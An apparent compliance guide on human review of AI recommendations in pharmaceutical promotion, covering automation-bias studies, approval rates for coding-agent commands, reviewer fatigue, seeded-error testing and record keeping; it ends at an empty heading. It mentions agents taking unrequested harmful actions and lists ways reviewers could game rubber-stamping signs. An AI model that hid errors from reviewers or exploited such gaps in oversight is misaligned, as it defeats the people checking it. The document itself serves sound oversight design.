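In a randomised experiment at a multinational drug company, Krakowski, Haftor and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, gave sales experts an AI tool and varied the work procedures, decision-making authority, training and incentives that came with it. Those whose arrangements were matched to their style of thinking booked 40% more meetings with doctors and other decision-makers than colleagues without the tool and sold 16% more, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *AI that fits your personality boosts sales meetings by 40 percent*. The group with the standard arrangements booked 20% fewer meetings and sold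 20% less.

So the conditions under which people use a tool matter a great deal. But the experiment measured sales and use of the AI, and a representative who rightly rejected a recommendation to visit a paediatric neurologist would have lowered both.

### Salespeople and managers who override prices

Studies of pricing address this question more directly because they compare the results when people overruled the software with the results when they did not.

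Karlinsky Shichor (2018), in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, worked with an American company that sells aluminium to other businesses. She built a model of each salesperson from that person's past prices, so it consistently applied the pricing pattern that person usually followed. A salesperson first entered a price for each line of an order. For a random 60% of orders, the salesperson then saw the model's price and could accept it, move towards it or ignore it.

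Over eight working days, the salespeople used the tool's recommendation on 248 of 2,480 lines (10%). Almost all of them said that the tool might suit colleagues but that their own clients were "different". This is a common reaction. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies in which people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable and did not think the task needed a personal touch.

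Even so, the average profit per line was $103.29 when salespeople saw the model's price and $93.76 when they did not. The published version, *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* (Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, 2024), reports a gain of 11%. That is a large gain for so few changed prices. If it all came from the 248 lines with changed prices, each earned about $95 extra, roughly double the average profit. This is possible because the model mainly corrected prices so high that the company would have lost the sale and earned nothing. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so the true gain may be smaller.

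Many of the refusals probably cost the company money. In Karlinsky Shichor's simulation, letting the model set every price raised expected profit by 5.3% over the salespeople's own prices. Splitting the orders between the salespeople and the model raised it by 6.8%. The salespeople were better than the model at pricing uncommon products and orders from unfamiliar clients.

Similarly, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) found that merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode a data-driven tool. Their overrides helped with products with growing sales but hurt with mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so a merchant is more likely to know something that isn't yet in the data.

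The largest experiments took place at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where algorithms set discounts and category managers can override them with deeper ones (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). The first experiment covered about 33,000 products and tested the half of these overrides that a forecast of profit margins ranked lowest. Blocking them for randomly chosen groups of products raised profit by an estimated 237%. The percentage is probably so large because such heavily discounted products earned little to begin with. In a second experiment with 650,000 products, the company blocked every override in the test group. Revenue on the affected products fell, and profit did not change significantly. Blocking the overrides that the forecast had ranked in the better half reduced profit.

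At Zalando, pricing managers then approved the category managers' discounts in batches that could contain thousands of products. They checked only whether the overall level of discount suited the country. This check could not separate the good overrides from the bad ones, although a fairly simple forecast partly could. Similarly, a manager who checks only the total of a target list before approving it cannot tell which overrides in it are good.

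Overriding AI is not always harmful. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me* describes a field experiment at a European savings bank that compared investment advice from AI alone with advice from AI and a banker together. The results went against the worry that people would override AI inefficiently. People also notice absurd errors that an unsupervised algorithm lets through. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall a textbook that pricing software offered for $23 million.

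### Doctors who get wrong advice

In the pricing experiments, people were often too reluctant to follow the software, but doctors in recent trials followed a language model too readily when it was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

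The average covers all six cases, so if the errors had no effect on the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. The comparison group got correct advice, which may have raised its scores and widened the gap, so the trial cannot show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without AI. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians, found that showing accuracy ratings beside the recommendations raised scores by 7.6 points.

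In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians, nearly all of them fully trained, questions about skin diseases. They recorded each physician's answer before showing them a language model's answer and its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

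The dangerous cases were the 48 in which the physician was right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, or about 65%. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so a physician who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, the result should worry anyone who reviews promotional claims, because nearly all of them come with a reference.

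*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with mammograms that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

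### Programmers who approve an agent's commands

AI coding agents can require a programmer's permission before they run a command. A programmer may answer dozens of these requests in a day, so answering them is the closest well-documented parallel to approving an agent's emails one at a time.

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole pieces of work. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

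Anthropic then tested whether people notice a bad request. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

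Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the testers caught six of these. Using both the testers and the software would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Human approval added very little here because the testers were even worse at noticing the commands that the software missed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify, since it was replacing manual approval with the automatic check. The company's data from real use also suggest that the automatic check is safer. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker because users chose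 their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping concerns doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that they had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx listed claims for tests or procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and a doctor signed the denials in batches.

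The doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims, which left very little time for careful work on difficult cases. Even if they spent no time on the rest, they could have given a full minute to only one claim in 50.

Cigna disputed the account. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology, not AI, and pointed out that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment. The complaint is that nobody examined the individual cases, but the short review times do not establish that the denials were wrong. If the software's rule was correct for a particular test, a doctor who read the whole file would have reached the same result.

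Patients sued, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that signing the software's output did not count as one. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed parts of the case and let others continue, but did not rule on whether the patients' account was true. A drug company whose policy promises review by a qualified person could face the same argument about a target list if its records show that the reviewer approved 2,000 names in five seconds.

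### When people and AI do better together

A person and an AI together do not reliably make better decisions than the AI alone. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with AI did better on average than people without it, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI on their own.

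Later trials of doctors fit this pattern. In a 2024 trial summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two newer randomised trials in which AI helped physicians, though again physicians using AI did not automatically do better than AI alone. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) reports that Alex Moehring's work with fact-checkers and radiologists also gave disappointing results.

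An experiment on clinical trial data had a more encouraging result. In *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Clinical Data Cleaning* (Purri, Patel and Deurell, 2025), ten experienced reviewers looked for planted inconsistencies in patients' records, such as a side effect with the wrong severity score. They worked first with spreadsheets and then with an AI tool called Octozi. With the tool, the share of their judgements that were wrong fell from 54.67% to 8.48%, and they got through six times as much data. All three authors worked for Octozi's maker, and the reviewers always used the tool second, after they had had some practice.

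Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Real errors found | Real errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 29 | 5 | 36 |
| With Octozi | 96 | 12 | 7 |

The catch rate therefore rose only from 85% to 89%. Octozi's algorithms alone found 97.5% of the errors in the test data, but only 77% of their flags were correct. The reviewers were good at dismissing false flags but seem to have dismissed some correct ones too. Such review helps anyone whose main problem is too many false alarms, but the result is much weaker evidence that people catch what an AI gets wrong.

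*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked outside the laboratory for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and found none. Notes from consultations with and without the chatbot were almost impossible to tell apart. This is evidence against blind copying, but the notes would look just as similar if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

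### Why bad recommendations get through

Suppose a representative for Tamrivex receives 40 suggested visits on Monday morning. One is to a neurologist who moved to a children's hospital last month. The database still lists the neurologist's old workplace, and the screen shows the reason for the visit as "high prescriber of epilepsy medicines".

Automation bias begins when the representative sees the recommendation before any other information. The recommendation comes with a plausible reason, so looking further seems unnecessary. *Black Box Warning* cites aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or use all of what they have. The aluminium salespeople had some protection from this because they entered their own price before they saw the model's.

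People also miss rare things more often, and nearly all of the representative's previous suggestions were fine. In a simulated baggage search by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

This is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose something looks slightly odd in half of all bad suggestions and in 5% of good ones. If 500 of 1,000 suggestions are bad, 250 bad ones and 25 good ones look odd, so an odd-looking suggestion is 91% likely to be bad. If only ten are bad, five bad ones and about 50 good ones look odd, and the likelihood drops to 9%. A representative who ignores the oddity will then be right ten times out of eleven, and will learn to ignore it faster. But if a bad suggestion could harm a patient, every odd-looking one is worth checking.

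Time pressure makes the check less likely. Looking up where the neurologist works now takes perhaps two minutes. Doing the same for all 40 suggestions would take 80 minutes, and the first visit is at nine. In one of the trials that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians made better treatment decisions with GPT-4 but took longer.

Sometimes more time would not help, because the reviewer lacks the information needed to spot the error. If the screen shows this neurologist's old hospital and the representative has never met the neurologist, nothing looks wrong. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

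A person can also catch a bad recommendation by having information that the model lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after the example of a model that predicts someone will go to the cinema as usual because its data do not include the person's broken leg. A representative who has heard about the neurologist's move can stop a visit that would look sensible to a reviewer at headquarters.

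Evidence is mixed on whether showing the AI's reasons helps people catch bad recommendations. In an experiment with factory workers who inspected electronic products, *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports a median error rate five times lower with an AI that explained its judgement than with one that did not. But *AI Consilium* cites a study in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI recommendations from misleading clinicians, and another in which explanations made physicians agree with the AI more often even though the explanations contained errors. The results may differ because an inspector can look at the product and see whether it has a defect. An explanation such as "high prescriber of epilepsy medicines" can be true of the neurologist without showing where the neurologist works.

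The last obstacle is that refusing a recommendation is harder than accepting it. Accepting takes one click, but a representative who refuses may have to choose a reason from a menu, find another doctor to visit and explain the refusal to a manager whose dashboard counts accepted suggestions. BCG (2021) warned drug companies against measuring representatives on how closely they follow next-best-action advice, mainly because it would turn them against the software. Such a target also makes human approval a weaker check, since it penalises representatives for every refusal, including the correct ones.

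### What a 99% approval rate means

A high approval rate looks like evidence of rubber-stamping, but it may only mean that the recommendations are good. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 990 are sound and ten are bad. Four reviewers could handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Bad ones refused | Sound ones refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
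| Makes a few mistakes | 7 | 3 | 99% |
| Refuses ten at random | Probably none | 10 | 99% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first three reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches every bad recommendation and another catches almost none. The fourth reviewer's rate differs by one percentage point, which is hard to detect in a short record. If about 1% of recommendations are bad, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row, because there is a 37% chance that all 100 are sound. The chance of approving 500 in a row is below 1%, so a run that long would be suspicious, but only if the company knows that about 1% of the recommendations are bad.

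If it does know this, the approval rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = share refused / share that are bad

If 1% of recommendations are bad and a reviewer refuses 0.2% of all recommendations, the reviewer caught at most 20% of the bad ones, and fewer if any refusals were mistaken. This calculation gives no useful limit when the share refused is at least as large as the share that is bad.

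For the same reason, the 97% approval rate for Claude Code is less informative than the experiment with the dangerous command. Most commands in real use are harmless, so a careful programmer would approve nearly all of them. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users do engage with decisions large enough to be worth reading, though they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach. A low approval rate doesn't prove that people are checking carefully either. The aluminium salespeople ignored 90% of the prices and probably lost money by doing so.

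To tell these reviewers apart, a company needs to know how long they looked, what they opened and whether they reject recommendations that someone else has shown to be wrong. The 1.2 seconds at Cigna are damaging whatever the approval rate was. Asking reviewers how they work is less reliable, since people describe very different habits in the same words. In an account published in Fortune (2026), "human in the loop" covered three radically different ways of working among 244 consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem.

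### Which findings apply to promotion

Sales representatives who judge AI-suggested visits most resemble the salespeople in the pricing experiments. They know their customers, look at one case at a time and are confident in their own judgement. They will probably refuse too many routine suggestions and be most useful with unusual doctors, so a company that wants to override their refusals should start with the routine cases.

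It would be unwise to assume that the effect on profit carries over to compliance. In all the pricing studies, a bad decision was one that lost money. Visiting the paediatric neurologist would be improper but profitable, and a representative with a sales bonus has no financial reason to refuse. At QOL Medical, the list of positive breath tests and the representatives' targets pushed in the same direction. No experiment described here tested whether salespeople turn down a profitable recommendation because it is improper.

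A campaign manager who approves an agent's emails one by one is in a position closer to that of the programmers. The work is repetitive, nearly every request is harmless, and each one interrupts something else, so the decline over a long session very likely applies here too. The 13.6% figure is not suitable for a workload calculation, because a manager who has to answer for a campaign may read more carefully than a paid tester, but a wrong hospital is much harder to spot than a command that deletes files.

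For medical, legal and regulatory reviewers, the trials with physicians are the better guide, because both groups are trained people who compare fluent text with evidence. The finding about citations matters most, because an AI-written claim about Tamrivex that cites a real but irrelevant study looks just like a well-supported one. The size of the effect is less certain. The advice was wrong in about one in eight decisions in the citation study, for 12 of the 50 mammograms, and in three of the six cases given to the misled physicians in Pakistan. If a company's system is wrong less often, its errors will be easier to miss. On the other hand, reviewers at a drug company can ask a colleague or return to a document the next day.

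Reviewers of promotion are also less likely to learn of their mistakes than the salespeople were. A salesperson who sets the wrong price often finds out within days, when the client refuses it, but a reviewer who approves a visit to the wrong doctor usually hears nothing. If that doctor prescribes the drug, the visit counts as a success in the sales figures.

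## Setting up the review and testing that it works

Reviewers and the company cannot learn from bad approvals they never hear about, so whoever sets up the review has to plan from the start how to find the mistakes that reviewers miss.

### Choosing the reviewer

The reviewer has to be able to do the job without the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI in software development, proposes testing this regularly by having reviewers look for known faults unaided. For Tamrivex, the company could give a candidate 50 unranked names and see whether the candidate picks out the neurologists who treat only children. Someone who can't do that is unlikely to notice when the agent gets it wrong.

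Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting an AI's mistakes. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online panel members on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and the panel members 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

The case for an independent reviewer rests more on incentives than on experiments. As with target lists, the reviewer should be outside the brand and sales teams. The reviewer should also be outside the team that installed the agent, because that team has to show that people use it. A sales representative can turn down a suggested visit but should not approve the list that the visit came from.

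A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently. Reviewers gain some of this if a refusal stands until a named person outside sales overturns it in writing. If that person overturns most refusals, the reviewer has very little authority in practice.

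A form from the State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation* asks whether the reviewer can honestly say before release, "If this is wrong, it's on me". This is a good question if the reviewer has the power to refuse release, but otherwise it only shifts the blame to them.

### What the screen shows

Approval screens often name an action without showing its effect. A campaign manager asked to "Approve action 4471", for example, couldn't tell what approving it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about AI agents that work with people's files. In 31 of them, the request for approval showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

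For a Tamrivex email, the screen could look like this:

| Part of the screen | Unhelpful version | Helpful version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Approve action 4471 | Send the dosing email to Dr Weber on Tuesday |
| Reasons | High-value target | 38 prescriptions for epilepsy medicines last quarter; diagnoses unknown |
| Source data | CRM | Workplace is a children's hospital, according to its website on December 1 |
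| What changed | Blank | The CRM had a different workplace at the last approval |
| What the agent left out | Blank | 85 general practitioners who renew Tamrivex prescriptions, because it expects few sales from them |

Showing reviewers more detail does not always improve their review. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who saw a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

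Showing assumptions is still worthwhile in promotion. A line reading "Europe: 33 countries, including the UK" could have exposed the mistake in the Pluvicto order if the reader knew the campaign was only for the EU. But a company should not judge a new screen by how much reviewers like it, because they may like it for making them more confident.

Researchers disagree about whether explaining an AI's advice helps people avoid relying on it when it is wrong. *ReviseMate* (2025) cites studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice without much reducing their reliance on wrong advice. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only when they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

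These findings are compatible because the label "high-value target" only gives the reviewer a reason to agree, while a link to the hospital's staff page lets the reviewer check. For a promotional claim, the screen should show the study passage that is supposed to support it, not just the reference. The physicians in the skin-disease experiment abandoned correct answers mostly when a source seemed to support the AI.

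### Whether the reviewer judges first

A company can require reviewers to record their own decision before they see the AI's. *ReviseMate* describes this as a promising way to reduce over-reliance on the AI.

Deciding first doesn't determine what people do next, though. The physicians answered first and still abandoned some right answers, while the aluminium salespeople set their own price first and then ignored advice that was mostly good.

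Seeing the AI's answer also has benefits. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who checked requests for court rulings against defendants who had not responded to a lawsuit. They did worse than the AI on every requirement when they worked without its help. With its help, they caught most of its mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by accepting the mistakes they missed.

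The best order of review depends on what is being reviewed. Someone reviewing an email can read all of it and note any problems before opening the AI's flags. Someone reviewing a list of 2,000 doctors can't judge them all this way, but can write down the acceptable specialties and data sources before seeing any names.

For single contacts, the reviewer could judge a random one in ten before seeing the agent's answer. With the 300 exceptions a week in the workload example, this would be 30 a week. If after ten weeks the reviewer has disagreed with the agent on 20% of these and on 2% of the rest, the reviewer is probably deferring to the agent whenever its answer is visible.

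### How many items in one session

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, often long before anything visibly goes wrong. Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command supports this, since testers refused it less often late in a session. Some users stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports about agents and files, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval.

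Sending a reviewer fewer requests can plausibly make review safer, but only if the dangerous action is still among them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can have the worse outcome because its reviewer is tired.

None of these works gives a limit for promotional decisions. A reasonable start would be two-hour sessions of 24 items, at five minutes each. The 300 exceptions would then take 13 sessions a week. The company can compare how many known errors reviewers catch early and late in a session, and shorten the sessions if reviewers catch clearly fewer late on.

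When the queue exceeds the limit, the agent has to wait. Otherwise reviewers will rush to keep to the limit. If a decision cannot wait for a competent reviewer, it should be governed by rules that someone approved in advance, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends.

### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an email protects one doctor. To protect the others, somebody has to find out why the agent proposed it.

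A reviewer who refuses a contact should choose a cause from a short list, such as wrong data, wrong rule, wrong text or a forbidden source, and explain it in a sentence. The system sends the refusal to the person who maintains the part at fault, who has perhaps two working days to search for other contacts with the same fault, correct the cause and tell the reviewer what happened. If the error could harm a patient, the agent stops making that kind of contact until the cause is corrected.

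Someone should sort the refusals before feeding them back into the model, because the pricing experiments showed that some overrides add information and others lose money. If a representative dismisses a visit because of the long drive, feeding that refusal back could also lead the model to rate the doctor as unimportant. A refusal on compliance grounds should become a block rather than a lower score, because new sales data can raise a score again.

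### The seeded-error test

In a seeded-error test, the company places known errors among real items and counts how many the reviewers find. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers use a similar measure, the share of planted flaws that neither the monitoring software nor the people find. It reports that outside testers have tried to get errors past the AI monitors, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who work behind them.

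The errors should resemble ones that have happened, at the company or in published cases, and should be ones the reviewers are there to catch. If software checks every recipient's country, the company should test that check separately and not spend reviewers' time on it.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science that can also be used to test human reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified correct version and makes one known change to a copy. For Tamrivex, two people outside the review team would agree that an email is sound, then delete "alongside another epilepsy medicine" from a copy. If they cannot agree, they should use a different email, or one whose faults the PMCPA has already ruled on.

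Changing only one thing makes the result easier to interpret. A catch should count only if the reviewer names the right fault, because a reviewer might refuse the email over its subject line without noticing the missing phrase. The correct version goes to a different reviewer. Without correct versions, a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score.

The same procedure compares how many errors reviewers catch after a neutral request and after an explicit instruction to audit. If they catch, say, 50% in ordinary work and 85% when told to look for errors, they have the skill, and the company should look at their workload. If they catch 50% both times, they probably need training or better information on the screen.

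Seeded items must never reach a doctor. An invented doctor would be easy to spot, because a careful reviewer would not find the name on any hospital's website. The screen can show a real doctor's details while the sending system holds a company address. The company also needs several other safeguards:

- The email tool has a list of seeded items and refuses to send them, whatever the reviewer decides.
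- The system withdraws each item and tells the reviewer it was a test as soon as the reviewer has decided. A representative must learn this before setting off on a visit.
- Every day, someone checks that the number of items withdrawn matches the number placed. The day's approved emails do not go out until it does.
- The system keeps seeded items out of the CRM, the model's training data and the campaign results.

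The company should try all of this with a harmless message first. In the UK, a signatory should not sign a real certificate for seeded material, so the test has to stop before the signature. Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not when.

Testing reviewers with a few seeded errors every week works better than testing them once a year. Adding six a week to the 300 exceptions takes half an hour of review and produces 60 results in ten weeks. The company should also run a larger batch after changing the agent's model, the screen or the review team.

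Seeding errors can distort the result, because people notice errors more often when errors are common. This matters little for the exceptions, since 45 to 90 of the 300 in the workload example already contained real errors. But if reviewers see every contact and 1% are wrong, seeding another 2% triples the error rate and probably makes the reviewers look better than they are.

### When reviewers catch 42 of 60

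Suppose the Tamrivex reviewers handled 60 seeded errors of five types over ten weeks:

| Type of error | Example | Seeded | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doctor | The neurologist works at a children's hospital | 12 | 10 |
| Missing information | The email omits the need for another epilepsy medicine | 12 | 9 |
| Unsupported claim | The cited study is real but does not support the claim | 12 | 5 |
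| Bad timing | The email dates from before the liver warning | 12 | 11 |
| Forbidden source | A laboratory result triggered the contact | 12 | 7 |
| Total | | 60 | 42 |

The catch rate is 42/60, or 70%. Another 60 errors would probably give a slightly different figure, so the company should calculate a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed rate *p*, the number of errors *n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

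interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 60, the interval runs from about 57% to 80%. This assumes that the errors are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if one tired reviewer missed half of the 18 in a single afternoon.

Suppose the company decided before the test to consider looser approval only if the whole interval was above 70%, and to stop relying on the review if the whole interval was below 70%. The result supports neither step. The company should leave the agent's freedom unchanged, work on the type of error its reviewers catch least often, and test again. It should also stop claiming that its reviewers catch 90% of errors, because that figure is hard to reconcile with the result.

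Unsupported claims are the obvious place to start. The result, five out of 12, comes from a small sample and has an interval from about 19% to 68%, but it is enough reason to check what the screen shows. If the screen shows only the reference, the company can add the passage and seed another dozen errors of this type.

The result also changes the workload estimate, which had 87 of 150 errors getting through each week, with the software flagging 60%. Using the interval, the estimate becomes about 78 to 98. If reviewers catch 70% of the flagged errors, they and the software together stop only 42% of all errors, so improving the software's flags may help more than training the reviewers. To measure this combined rate directly, the company has to seed errors among all of the agent's contacts before the software selects the exceptions.

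Sixty errors are too few to rank individual reviewers. If each reviewer is given 15, two equally good reviewers could easily find 8 and 13. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take around 320 errors, or roughly a year at six a week.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

Between tests, the approval system's own data can show that something may be wrong.

| Sign | What looks suspicious | Innocent explanation | How to game it |
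|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Approving a 300-word email in eight seconds | The reviewer read the same text yesterday | Leave the screen open |
| Refusals by reviewer | One reviewer refuses far fewer items than the others | That reviewer gets easier items | Refuse a few harmless items |
| Identical comments | "Checked, no issues" on 200 items | Standard wording suits routine items | Have an AI vary the wording |
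| Errors found later | Many errors in items that one reviewer approved | The items became wrong after approval | Record corrections as routine updates |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This is too strict for a short record, because when errors are rare, even a perfect reviewer may find nothing to refuse for a while.

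A record without refusals can be damaging in court. In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled against the US government for terminating more than 1,400 humanities grants. Staff had used ChatGPT to identify grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, without defining the term, and ChatGPT had included a study of whaling. According to Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026), the court noted that there was no example of a person disagreeing with ChatGPT's rationale and acting differently. If 1,400 such judgements each had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be less than one in a million.

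A reviewer's activity is weak evidence of a good review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A campaign manager could likewise open every tab and spend four minutes reviewing a doctor without looking up the hospital.

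Errors found later are the most useful of these signs, but only if someone searches for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording each defect's severity and whether someone found it during review, between review and release, or after release. If the number found after release rises while the amount of checking stays the same, either the agent is producing more errors or the reviewers are missing more. Testing the reviewers with seeded errors can show which is happening.

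All of these signs are reasons to talk to the reviewers and look more closely, but they don't prove that anything is wrong. If a company publishes a target for any of them, reviewers will soon meet it, whether or not their reviews improve.

### The record to keep

Clause 8.6 of the ABPI Code requires companies to record who received the material, how they received it and when it was first used. Companies must also keep the certificate and the material in the form the signatory certified, and show all these records to the PMCPA or the MHRA on request. They must keep the records for at least three years after the material's final use. If the company first sends a Tamrivex email in January 2027 and last uses it in December 2028, it must keep the records until at least December 2031.

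This record shows what went out, but not why the agent chose those doctors or what the approver saw. For decisions by an AI agent, the company should add:

- the version of the model, its instructions, and the rules and list in force at the time
- the agent's recommendation and the reasons it gave
- a copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it, with the source data
- the reviewer's name, decision and comments, the time taken, and any judgement made before seeing the AI's answer
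- any later correction, and who made it

The approval record needs a copy of the screen the reviewer saw, because a link to the CRM shows only the current data. If someone corrects a neurologist's workplace to a children's hospital after the approval, the link will show the hospital and make a reasonable approval look careless.

In the grants case, the court used the prompts and outputs to reconstruct how staff had made the decisions, and criticised the government for failing to hand over some of this material at first. A drug company should assume that its own prompts could become evidence.

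Three years may be too short a time to keep records in the United States. QOL Medical began giving its free breath tests in 2018 and settled in 2024. But the records contain personal data about doctors, so keeping everything forever would conflict with the GDPR. The company should set a period for each kind of record and write down the reason.

### What the US Justice Department asks

When US prosecutors decide how to resolve a case against a company, they consider how good its compliance program was. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions for them to consider, starting with whether the program is well designed and has the resources and authority it needs to work. The September 2024 update added questions about AI, including the extent of human involvement, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules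 for Company Talks* (2024).

A memo of December 3, 2026 supplements that guidance. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires, but it also covers ordinary business software. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, Robinson (2026) explains that prosecutors should examine what a company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for oversight and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. They should also ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of people's instructions, decisions, warnings and actions, and of what the system did.

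One of the memo's sample questions is whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside firms. This would be hard for a Tamrivex campaign that runs through a CRM, an email tool and a publisher. If a company chose zero data retention, meaning that the AI supplier does not store prompts and outputs, prosecutors are to ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence.

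Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memo creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular way of keeping records. The published accounts of the memo also don't mention any rule that a person must approve each action. But permissions and an instruction to "follow the law" do not by themselves show that controls are effective. In the Department of Justice's announcement (2026), a co-chair of its AI task force encouraged companies to limit agents' authority, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing.

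Prosecutors may give credit to a programme that took the risks seriously, even if it failed to prevent misconduct. A seeded-error test is good evidence that the company did so, but it also documents what the company knew. If a test shows that reviewers miss 30% of errors and the company does nothing, it may be worse off than if it had never run the test. The memo also notes that the department can bring civil cases under the False Claims Act, the usual basis for cases over false claims to federal health programmes.

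### When to give the agent more or less freedom

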